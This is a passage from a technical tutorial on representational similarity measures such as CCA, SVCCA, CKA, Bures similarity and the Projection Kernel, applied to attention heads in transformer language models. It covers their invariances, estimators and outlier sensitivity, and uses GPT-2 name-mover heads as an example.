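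SVCCA's 99% threshold applies to variance, which is proportional to the squared singular values. If a head has two directions with singular values 10 and 1, the first explains $100/101$, or just over 99%, of the variance, so SVCCA keeps only that direction. Code that applies the threshold to the sum of the unsquared singular values keeps both, because the first accounts for only $10/11$, or about 91%, of that sum. Some studies use no threshold. For instance, *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) keeps a fixed number $K$ of top directions from each network and averages the $K$ correlations.

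The denominators also differ. As written, the summary formula of Raghu and colleagues divides the summed correlations by the size of the smaller layer, whereas Kornblith and colleagues divide by the smaller number of directions kept. If 20 directions are kept from each of two 64-dimensional heads and the correlations are perfect, the first formula gives 0.31 and the second gives 1. The second is the sensible choice for heads because the first mixes similarity with dimensionality.

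PWCCA keeps every direction but weights the correlations:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$, and $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical variable, which is the projection of $X$ onto its $i$-th canonical direction, scaled to unit length. A canonical variable that accounts for much of $X$ gets a large weight. In the example all correlations are 1, so no weighting can change the average.

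The weights come from only one of the two heads, so swapping $X$ and $Y$ can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues handled this by adding the scores from both orders. A less obvious problem is that the absolute values make the weights depend on the axes. Suppose a direction's activity has total size 1. If it all falls in one column, the direction gets weight 1. If it spreads evenly over $m$ columns, the weight is $\sqrt m$, which for 768 columns is almost 28. Two directions with equal variance can therefore count very differently. (The 64-column table $Z_hR_h$ also gives a different PWCCA from the full head output, for the same reason.)

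Squaring both the inner products and the correlations in the PWCCA formula removes the dependence on axes. The result, as Kornblith and colleagues prove, is ordinary linear regression, or the fraction of the variance of $X$ that a linear function of $Y$ explains:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{LR}} = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

This is also asymmetric, but the asymmetry has a clear meaning, because one head may predict another much better than the reverse.

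### CKA with an RBF kernel

Linear CKA measures the similarity of two tokens by an inner product. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel measures it by distance instead:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is now the $i$-th row of $X$. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. The steps are:

1. Compute the distances between all pairs of tokens, separately for each head.
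2. Set $\sigma$ for each head to a fixed fraction of that head's median distance.
3. Fill in the two kernel matrices, then centre them by subtracting row means and column means and adding back the overall mean.
4. Apply the general CKA formula, summing entry-by-entry products.

Centring by subtraction takes about $n^2$ operations, whereas multiplying by the full matrix $H$ takes about $n^3$. The cross-covariance shortcut has no exact equivalent here, so the computation needs the $n \times n$ matrices. For 10,000 tokens, storing one such matrix for each of 144 heads would take 115 gigabytes.

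The example gives a CKA of 0.92 when $\sigma$ equals the median distance and 0.999 when $\sigma$ is 0.4 times the median. The higher value comes from the narrower kernel, not from a closer resemblance. When the kernel is narrow and the tokens are few, each token is similar only to itself, so both kernel matrices approach the identity matrix, and any two such matrices have a CKA near 1.

### Normalised Bures similarity and Procrustes distance

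Procrustes analysis measures how closely a rotation can bring one table onto another. For tables of equal width, the squared Procrustes distance is

$$\min_{Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_*$$

where the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a table's singular values, and $Q$ may include a reflection. If $Y^{\mathsf T}X = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ is a singular value decomposition, the best $Q$ is $UV^{\mathsf T}$.

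Normalised Bures similarity (NBS) compares Gram matrices, using a quantity that physicists call fidelity and use to tell quantum states apart:

$$\mathrm{NBS} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\big[(K^{1/2}LK^{1/2})^{1/2}\big]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)}} = \frac{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) prove the second equality, which connects the two ideas, in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*. NBS is the cosine of the smallest angle that a rotation can achieve between $X$ and $Y$, with each table treated as one long vector. Equivalently, when both tables are scaled to unit norm, NBS is 1 minus half the squared Procrustes distance. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) uses this angle as its distance between representations.

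The second form is better for computation because it requires only the singular values of a 64 × 64 matrix, whereas the matrix square roots in the first form take on the order of $n^3$ operations, or $10^{12}$ for 10,000 tokens. It also works for heads of different widths, because appending zero columns to the narrower matrix doesn't change the result.

In the example, $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ has singular values 2 and 4, so the NBS is $6/\sqrt{4\times 10} \approx 0.95$. The squared Procrustes distance is $4 + 10 - 12 = 2$. A direct check gives the same value, since no rotation reduces the distance and the last two tokens are each off by 1.

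CKA sums the squares of the singular values where NBS sums the values themselves, so CKA depends more on the strongest shared directions. Harvey and colleagues derived bounds between the two. For two heads of rank 64, the bounds are

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{64} \le \mathrm{NBS}^2 \le 64\,\mathrm{CKA}$$

Under these bounds, a CKA of 0.5 is compatible with any NBS from 0.09 to 1. Harvey and colleagues also report that the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three, so a threshold chosen for one shouldn't be used for the other. NBS has the advantage that its angle obeys the triangle inequality. If head A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C, which is useful when clustering heads.

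### Which linear maps leave the score unchanged

The table below shows how applying one linear map to the columns of $X$ and another to the columns of $Y$ affects each index. "Rotation" includes reflection, and uniform scaling multiplies all of $X$ or all of $Y$ by one number. The table also gives the computation needed for one pair of heads with $p$ columns each, ignoring constant factors.

| Index | Maps that leave the score unchanged | Operations | Largest working table |
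|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Every invertible map | $np^2$ | $n \times p$ |
| SVCCA | Rotation and uniform scaling; other invertible maps only if SVCCA keeps the same directions | $np^2$ | $n \times p$ |
| PWCCA | Uniform scaling | $np^2$ | $n \times p$ |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | $np^2$ | $p \times p$ |
| RBF CKA | Rotation; uniform scaling if $\sigma$ follows the median distance | $n^2p$ | $n \times n$ |
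| NBS | Rotation and uniform scaling | $np^2 + p^3$ | $p \times p$ |

The row for PWCCA describes the head that supplies the weights. Any invertible map of the other head leaves the score unchanged.

Raghu and colleagues favoured invariance to every invertible map. The argument is that the next layer can undo such a map with its own weights, leaving the network's behaviour the same. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training depends on scale, and that networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components. An index that discards scale cannot detect this similarity.

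Their mathematical objection applies to any index with this invariance. Take two tables $X$ and $Y$ with $n$ rows, $p \ge n$ columns and rank $n$. Add $p - n$ rows to each, independent of the rows already there, so that both become square and invertible. Call the results $X'$ and $Y'$, and let $A = X'^{-1}Y'$. This $A$ is invertible, and $XA = Y$. An index $s$ that ignores invertible maps must then give

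$$s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)$$

for any third table $Z$. Since $X$ and $Y$ were arbitrary, every such representation gets the same score against $Z$, whatever it encodes.

Centring removes one dimension, so two heads of rank 64 have a CCA of exactly 1 on any sample of 65 tokens. With 10,000 tokens this is a minor problem for single heads, but it can rule out CCA for wide layers.

### The layer-matching test

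Kornblith and colleagues tested how well the indices match corresponding layers across networks with the same architecture, where the correct match is known. They trained ten copies of a small ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, starting each from different random weights. For every layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted how often it was in the same position. The table shows these results alongside those for their translation encoders, which have 12 sublayers each.

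| Index | Convolutional network | Transformer, sublayer's own output | Transformer, stream after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| CCA, mean square | 10.6% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 89.5% | 75.9% |
| SVCCA, mean square | 15.1% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
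| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ = 0.2 × median | 80.6% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ = 0.4 × median | 99.1% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ = 0.8 × median | 99.3% | 93.6% | 90.0% |

The first column was the 2019 evidence for CKA, and it is strong. Guessing among about ten layers would succeed roughly one time in ten, so the CCA family did little better than chance. Mean CCA did much worse than chance, which suggests that it systematically favoured certain wrong layers. SVCCA used the recommended 99% threshold, and none of the other thresholds that Kornblith and colleagues tried revealed the layer structure either. Normalisation also mattered, because linear HSIC, which is the numerator of CKA alone, reached only 22.2%.

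In the Transformer results, by contrast, PWCCA and both versions of CCA beat linear CKA by nine or ten points on a sublayer's own output, which is the closest thing in the table to a head output. A plausible explanation is that the Transformers had more examples per dimension. An early layer of the convolutional network produces 16 channels at 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 numbers per image if every position counts separately, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The Transformers had 75,804 tokens for layers that have 512 dimensions in the standard Transformer, and single heads have even fewer dimensions.

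The test is therefore a poor reason to ignore CCA when comparing heads, and it makes sense to compute both if there are enough tokens. The test also didn't include individual heads, and it can't be repeated in the same form on the heads of one layer because they have no known counterparts across training runs.

### Minibatches for large token sets

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, needed CKA for layers too wide to hold in memory over a whole dataset. Their solution was to estimate HSIC on small batches and average. The standard HSIC estimate has a bias that depends on batch size, so they used an unbiased one:

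$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\ne j}K_{ij}L_{ij} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i + \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\sum_i l_i}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

where $n$ is the batch size, $k_i$ is the sum of row $i$ of $K$ without its diagonal entry, and $l_i$ is the same for $L$. For each batch, compute $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)$, $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,K)$ and $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L,L)$. Average each of the three over all batches, and only then divide. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 and went through the test set ten times, dividing it into new random batches each time.

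They also proved that the averages converge to the full-dataset values as the number of passes grows. The unbiased estimate is an average over all groups of four distinct examples, and random batching gives every group the same chance of landing in one batch. This fails if each batch is a run of consecutive tokens from one document, because groups that span documents then never occur, so tokens should be shuffled across documents first. With an RBF kernel, the bandwidth has to stay fixed across batches, since resetting it from each batch's median distance would change the kernel.

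A 256 × 256 matrix takes half a megabyte, so all 144 heads of GPT-2 small need about 75 megabytes instead of 115 gigabytes. This makes minibatches useful for RBF kernels. They are mostly unnecessary for linear CKA between heads, because $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ is a sum over tokens. A program can add up the products and column totals as it reads the text, then correct for the means at the end to get the exact value for any number of tokens.

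The unbiased version has a similar shortcut. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the squared lengths of row $i$ in the centred tables $X$ and $Y$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1 = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F^2 - \frac{n}{n-2}\sum_i a_ib_i + \frac{\sum_i a_i\,\sum_i b_i}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

which needs no Gram matrix. CKA with this estimator is the debiased CKA, which matters most when tokens are few.

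### Different numbers under the name CKA

Two papers can report different quantities under the name "CKA". *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) examined the code behind five publications and used 12 separate names to cover the versions of CKA found there. The versions differed in the kernel, in the HSIC estimator (standard, unbiased, or one that reduces the bias by leaving out the diagonal after centring), and in whether the code returns CKA or its arccosine.

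One experiment compared the versions on 100 pairs of tables. The first table in each pair was random, with 40 examples and 20 features, and the second was a copy with noise added, in increasing amounts across the pairs. Scores for the same pair varied widely between versions, and no simple rescaling converted one version's scores into another's.

The four-token example shows the same thing, by calculation:

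| Version of CKA | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear, standard estimator | 0.86 |
| Linear, unbiased estimator | 1.00 |
| Linear, standard estimator, as a rescaled angle | 0.66 |
| RBF, $\sigma$ = median distance | 0.92 |
| RBF, $\sigma$ = 0.4 × median distance | 0.999 |

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) rescales the angle as $1 - \arccos(\mathrm{CKA})/(\pi/2)$, so that 1 still means perfect similarity.

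Some of these differences shrink with more data. The unbiased formula needs at least four tokens, the number used here, and if each of the four outputs occurs 100 times, both linear estimators give 0.86. The experiment also had only 40 examples for 20 features, so its estimator effects are probably larger than they would be in a study of heads with 10,000 tokens. The choice between a score and an angle matters at any sample size, and the choice of kernel generally does too.

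A reader can only reproduce or compare a similarity score if the report states:

- the tensor, the text, the number of tokens and the preprocessing;
- the number of columns and the rank of each activation matrix;
- for CKA, the kernel, the HSIC estimator, and whether the number is a score, an angle or a rescaled angle;
- for an RBF kernel, the bandwidth rule, including whether each head has its own median;
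- for CCA and SVCCA, whether the average is over correlations or their squares, and what the sum is divided by;
- for SVCCA, the threshold, whether it applies to variances or singular values, and how many directions each head kept;
- for PWCCA, which head supplied the weights, or how the two orders were combined;
- for minibatch CKA, the batch size, the number of passes and how tokens were assigned to batches;
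- the code package and its version.

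## What the indices treat as the same

CKA and SVCCA were designed to compare networks trained separately. The axes of two such networks don't correspond, so an index for comparing them should give the same score however either network's activations are rotated. Heads in one model, however, all write into the same residual stream, and later layers read particular directions of it. Rotating one head's output or reversing its sign, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, would change what every later layer receives but not the head's CKA with any other head.

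### Four heads in one residual stream

A calculation with four made-up heads shows how much this invariance hides. Let $s$ be the signal (1, 1, −1, −1) over four tokens, and let $t$ be (1, −1, 1, −1), which is uncorrelated with $s$. Each head writes one of these signals along one axis of the residual stream.

| Head | What it writes | Linear CKA with A | Cosine with A, token by token | Overlap of output subspace with A's |
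|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $s$ along axis 1 | 1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 |
| B | $s$ along axis 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | $-s$ along axis 1 | 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 |
| D | $t$ along axis 1 | 0 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | 1 |

The cosine for D is +1 at tokens where $s$ and $t$ have the same sign and −1 where their signs differ, and it averages 0. Linear CKA, CCA, SVCCA and normalised Bures similarity all give B and C a similarity of 1 with A, and D a similarity of 0. With independent signals over a real sample of text, D's CKA with A would be slightly above 0.

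The cross-covariance table $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ between A and B has a single nonzero entry, 4, in row 1 and column 2. Between A and C, the only nonzero entry is −4, in row 1 and column 1. Linear CKA squares the entries and adds them up, which gives 16 in both cases because squaring removes the sign and adding removes the position.

B and C have very different effects on the rest of the model. A and B together write $s$ along two axes, and a later layer that reads only axis 2 depends entirely on B. The outputs of A and C sum to zero at every token. If someone took the CKA of 1 to mean that A and C are redundant and replaced C's output with a copy of A's, the sum along axis 1 would go from 0 to $2s$.

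When the two heads are in different layers, the cancellation affects only what comes after the later head. Any layer in between still receives A's output in full.

### Name movers and negative name movers

Some attention heads in real models oppose each other. The best-documented case is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

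To find the heads that directly affect the answer, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with what that head produced on a similar sentence with three random names. They then measured the change in the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the two names. Replacing head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), 9.9 or 10.0 made the gap much smaller. These heads are the name movers, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Replacing head 10.7 or 11.10 made the gap much larger, so these heads, which they called negative name movers, had been lowering the right name's score relative to the other name's.

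They also checked the weights by computing what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and counting how often that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for all three name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the negative name movers' weights and repeated the test, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. So a negative name mover passes the test for a name mover once its sign is reversed, just as reversing the sign of C gives A.

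This opposition is useful to the model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. An ablation that kept only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. The head also responds to the name movers. When McDougall and colleagues removed all three, the two negative heads suppressed the right name less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components.

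Nobody seems to have published the CKA between the outputs of name movers and negative name movers. There is some reason to expect a high value on IOI sentences. Suppose that at the last token a name mover writes $a\,u$ and a negative name mover writes $-b\,u$, where $u$ is the output direction of the right name and changes from sentence to sentence. One Gram matrix is then a multiple of the other, so the CKA is 1 with or without centring, while the cosine between the uncentred outputs is −1. Real heads also write other things, and their strengths vary between sentences, so the true figure could be well below 1. The value on ordinary text is even harder to guess. The measurement would be easy, since the model is public and the sentences come from 15 simple templates.

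Comparing attention patterns also wouldn't reveal that heads 10.0 and 10.7 oppose each other, because both attend to the right name from the end of an IOI sentence.

### Cosine and squared error

The simplest index that keeps direction is the mean cosine. For two heads with outputs $x_i$ and $y_i$ at token $i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

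It gives 0 for B, −1 for C and 0 for D. B and D get the same mean for different reasons, and the mean squared cosine separates them, because it is 0 for B and 1 for D. The mean cosine also counts every token equally, including tokens where a head writes almost nothing. A version that gives more weight to strong outputs treats each activation matrix as one long vector:

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(X^{\mathsf T}Y)}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

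The quantity $c$ is normalised Bures similarity without the rotation, so subtracting $c$ from the Bures similarity shows how much of the resemblance depends on rotating one of the heads. For A and C, the Bures similarity is 1 and $c$ is −1.

The 64-column tables that speed up CKA do not work here, because each head's table has its own axes. There is another shortcut. With $Z$ for the centred pre-projection outputs and $W_O$ for the blocks of the output matrix, the numerator for heads $h$ and $g$ is

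$$\mathrm{tr}(O_h^{\mathsf T}O_g) = \sum_{i,j}\left(Z_h^{\mathsf T}Z_g\right)_{ij}\left(W_O^h (W_O^g)^{\mathsf T}\right)_{ij}$$

Both tables on the right are 64 × 64. The first records how the two heads' internal signals vary together over the tokens, and the second records how the directions they write to line up. The cosine depends on both tables. Linear CKA uses the first table and each head's own output weights, but not the second table.

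Cosine ignores size, so a head that writes a tenth of another's output can still have a cosine of 1 with it. If size matters, relative squared error is a better choice:

$$\frac{\lVert X-Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert Y\rVert_F}{\lVert X\rVert_F}$$

The error is 0 when the two outputs are identical. Because the outputs are centred, it is 1 when a head's output is replaced by its mean. Substituting B for A gives an error of 2, C gives 4 and D gives 2, so all three are worse substitutes for A than its mean is. If two heads write outputs of equal size, $c$ must exceed 0.5 for one head's output to be a better substitute for the other's than the mean is. This condition is far stricter than a high CKA. It is also stricter than necessary if a simple function of one head's output, such as a sign reversal, could predict the other's.

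### The Projection Kernel

Cosine and squared error both depend on the text. The subspace score of Yamagiwa and colleagues, the Projection Kernel, asks only which directions two weight matrices can reach. Take an orthonormal basis for the 64-dimensional subspace of each head, and call the two bases $U$ and $U'$, each with 768 rows and 64 columns. Then

$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^{\mathsf T}U'\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

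The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If two subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the score is 10.

CCA and the Projection Kernel both compare subspaces by the principal angles between them, but CCA does this in token space and the Projection Kernel does it in the residual stream. Canonical correlations are the cosines of these angles. A and B share only a signal, so CCA gives them a high score and the Projection Kernel gives them a low one. The scores are reversed for A and D, which share only a direction.

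Random subspaces also overlap. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an average overlap score of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ for them in GPT-2 small, and their formula gives a standard deviation of only about 0.11. The average pair of heads, comparing weights of the same type, scores 7.65, which is more than 20 standard deviations higher. Scoring above the random baseline is therefore not unusual, and it is more informative to compare a pair with other pairs in the same model.

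Two tests of the Projection Kernel on the IOI circuit used labels for 36 of the 144 heads. The first compares the output weights of an earlier head with the query, key or value weights of a later one, to see whether the later head might read what the earlier one writes. It ranks all 9,504 pairs and uses the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) to measure how well the top of the ranking picks out labelled heads. A perfect ranking would get 1 and a random one roughly 0.25, since a quarter of the heads have labels. The Projection Kernel averaged 0.395 and the older Composition Score 0.265.

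The second test is more relevant to redundancy. It compares weights of the same type and checks whether heads with the same label, such as two name movers, score higher than other pairs. Besides PR-AUC, the table gives ROC-AUC, the chance that a random same-label pair scores above a random other pair.

| Index, computed on weights | PR-AUC, all weight types | PR-AUC, output weights | ROC-AUC, all weight types | ROC-AUC, output weights |
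|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.047 | 0.013 | 0.809 | 0.753 |
| Composition Score | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.785 | 0.663 |
| Linear CKA | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.715 | 0.676 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.787 | 0.816 |

The Projection Kernel leads when all weight types are taken together, mostly because of queries and keys. On output weights, which matter most for what a head adds to the residual stream, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity have higher PR-AUC, but nearly all of their advantage comes from the three name movers, which form only three pairs. The Projection Kernel scores higher than both in five of the other six classes, and it ranks the pair of negative name movers above 99.7% of other pairs. Its PR-AUC on the name movers is only 0.002, which suggests that heads can do the same job without an unusually large overlap between their output subspaces.

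The linear CKA in this test differs from the CKA between head outputs because it treats each head's 64 internal dimensions as if they were tokens and pairs them in order, the first with the first and so on. That order is arbitrary, since a head's internal dimensions can be rotated without changing its output. The calculation also ignores rotations of the residual stream, so it discards the axes that heads have in common and relies on axes specific to each head. These results are therefore weak evidence for or against CKA on activations.

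The Projection Kernel also ignores some differences. It gives the maximum score to A and C even though they cancel, and to A and D even though their signals are unrelated. It counts all 64 directions equally, including any that the head hardly uses on real text. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they note that IOI labels may favour some kinds of relationship over others. In the two other models they tried, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the Projection Kernel again had the highest PR-AUC for same-label pairs, but the values were only 0.027 and 0.032. A version of the Composition Score had a slightly higher ROC-AUC than the Projection Kernel in both models.

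### Comparing principal components

One way to account for how much a head uses each direction is to compare the principal components of its outputs. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, do this for vision transformers. Their spectral cosine similarity works as follows:

1. Find the principal components of each set of outputs, with a weight for each component, such as its singular value.
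2. Pick the two components, one from each set, with the highest cosine. Multiply that cosine by both weights to get $s_1$.
3. Set those two components aside and repeat for $s_2$, $s_3$ and so on, until one set runs out.
4. Compute

$$\mathrm{sim} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n (w_n w'_n)^2}}$$

where $w_n$ and $w'_n$ are the weights of the $n$-th components. The published formula uses the plain cosine. Since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, code should take the absolute value.

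Suppose two heads write along axes 1 and 2, one with singular values 3 and 1 and the other with 1 and 3. Their subspaces are identical, so the Projection Kernel gives the maximum of 2. The spectral similarity works out to $\sqrt{18/82} \approx 0.47$, because each head writes mainly along the axis where the other writes little.

The method can compare sets of outputs that come from different inputs. Basile and colleagues used it to compare each head's outputs on ImageNet with the same head's outputs on other image datasets. In OpenCLIP-L, heads in the first layers had almost the same principal components on every dataset, and similarity generally fell with depth. One late head that specialises in shades of grey differed sharply between ImageNet photographs and grayscale sketches of the same classes. The formula could also be used to compare two heads of a language model, but that would be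 a new application. The method would also give A and C a score of 1, because principal components don't depend on the sign of the outputs or on which token produced which output.

### Choosing an index for the question

| Question | Index | What the index leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Do two heads distinguish between tokens in the same way? | Linear CKA, Bures similarity or CCA | Direction and sign |
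| Do they push the stream the same way, or against each other? | Mean cosine, or $c$ | Relative size |
| Is one output a direct substitute for the other? | Relative squared error | Any function that would convert one into the other |
| Can they write to the same directions? | Projection Kernel on output weights | Text, signal, sign and strength |
| Do they write mainly along the same directions on a given text? | Spectral cosine similarity | Signal and sign |
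| Which head in another model corresponds to this one? | Linear CKA or Bures similarity | Direction and sign |

For two heads in the same model, it makes sense to report CKA and $c$ together. When CKA is high, a $c$ near 1 means that the heads add nearly proportional vectors, a $c$ near −1 means that they oppose each other, and a $c$ near 0 means that they probably carry similar information in different parts of the stream.

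Rotation invariance is the right property for comparing heads from separately trained models, because the models don't share axes and a cosine between their outputs is meaningless. A cosine can still be meaningful between a model and its fine-tuned copy, since the copy starts with the same axes and probably keeps most of them.

Ignoring the sign can cause errors even between models, because CKA could match a name mover in one model to a negative name mover in the other. Two checks would catch this. If the models share a vocabulary, a researcher can compute the copying test of Wang and colleagues for both heads, because promoting or suppressing a word means the same thing in any model. This check only works for heads that act directly on the output. The second check is to fit a single rotation between the two residual streams and apply it to every head before taking cosines. Two heads that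 oppose each other in one model will still oppose each other after this rotation, whereas Bures similarity fits a new rotation for each pair of heads, which can always turn an opposing pair into a matching one.

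## How a few outlying tokens set the score

CKA gives far more weight to tokens with large centred outputs. If a head's centred output at one token triples in length, that token's diagonal entry in the Gram matrix grows ninefold. CKA sums the products of the two heads' entries, so if the output triples in both heads, that token's diagonal term grows 81-fold. One token can therefore make two unrelated heads look alike, or two otherwise identical heads look different.

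### One long output among 1,000 tokens

Both effects appear in an example with 1,000 tokens and two heads whose outputs have a mean squared norm of 1, spread evenly over 20 dimensions. For each head, $X^{\mathsf T}X$ is about 50 times the 20 × 20 identity matrix, so its squared Frobenius norm is about 50,000. If the heads are independent, each of the 400 entries of $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ has an expected square of 2.5. The numerator of CKA is therefore about 1,000, and the score is about $1{,}000/50{,}000 = 0.02$.

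Now suppose both heads write an output of norm 30 at the same token, each in a direction of its own. After centring, this adds about $30^2 \times 0.999 \approx 899$ along one pair of directions in $X^{\mathsf T}Y$, and along one direction in each of $X^{\mathsf T}X$ and $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$. The score becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1{,}000 + 899^2}{50{,}000 + 2\times 50\times 899 + 899^2} \approx 0.85$$

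although the other 999 tokens are as unrelated as before.

For the opposite effect, start with two identical heads, which score 1, and move one token's output by 30 in one of them. The numerator barely changes, but the squared norm for the altered head rises from 50,000 to about 950,000:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{50{,}000 + 900}{\sqrt{50{,}000}\,\sqrt{950{,}000}} \approx 0.23$$

The same calculation for other sizes gives:

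| Norm of the shared output, or distance moved | Unrelated heads, long output in both | Identical heads, one output moved |
|---|---|---|
| No outlier | 0.02 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The distance at which an outlying token halves the score of two otherwise identical heads is about 18 here. It grows with the square root of the number of tokens, to about 58 with 10,000 tokens. A larger sample therefore reduces the effect of a token that occurs once, but not of a kind of token that recurs in every document.

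### The subset-translation theorem

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result that covers the second case. Take a centred activation matrix $X$ and a subset $S$ of its tokens. Leave the outputs in $S$ where they are, and add $c\,v$ to every other output, where $v$ is any unit vector. Call the result $Y$. As $c$ grows without limit,

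$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) \;\to\; \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mu_S\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$$

where

- $\rho$ is the fraction of tokens in $S$;
- $\mu_S$ is the mean of the original outputs in $S$;
- $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the mean squared norm of all the original outputs;
- $\mathrm{PR}(X)$ is the participation ratio of $X$, its effective number of dimensions.

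Davari and colleagues prove this by expanding the entries of both Gram matrices. The cross-covariance form of CKA gives a shorter route:

1. Let $b$ be a list with 1 for each moved token and 0 for the rest, minus its mean. After centring, $Y = X + c\,b\,v^{\mathsf T}$, and $\lVert b\rVert^2 = n\rho(1-\rho)$.
2. For large $c$, the term in $c^2$ dominates $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$, so $\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F \approx c^2 n\rho(1-\rho)$.
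3. In the same way, $\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F^2 \approx c^2\lVert X^{\mathsf T}b\rVert^2$. The vector $X^{\mathsf T}b$ is the sum of the original outputs over the moved tokens. Since all the outputs sum to zero, it equals $-n\rho\,\mu_S$.
4. The definition of the participation ratio gives $\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F = n\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$.
5. Dividing the third quantity by the other two cancels $c$ and $n$ and leaves the formula.

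In the limit, $Y$ only shows which tokens moved, and the score measures how much of the original head's structure consists of that same split, which is usually very little. For a random half of the tokens in the example above, the expected limit is about 0.0045. If the original head did almost nothing except separate the moved tokens from the rest, the limit would be close to 1. The limit doesn't depend on the direction $v$.

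After centring, moving everything outside $S$ by $c\,v$ is the same as moving $S$ by $-c\,v$. The theorem therefore applies when a single token moves, with $\rho = 1/n$ and a first factor of $1/(n-1)$. For a token of typical norm in the example, the limit is $\sqrt{20}/999 \approx 0.0045$, so the score of 0.23 is still well above it.

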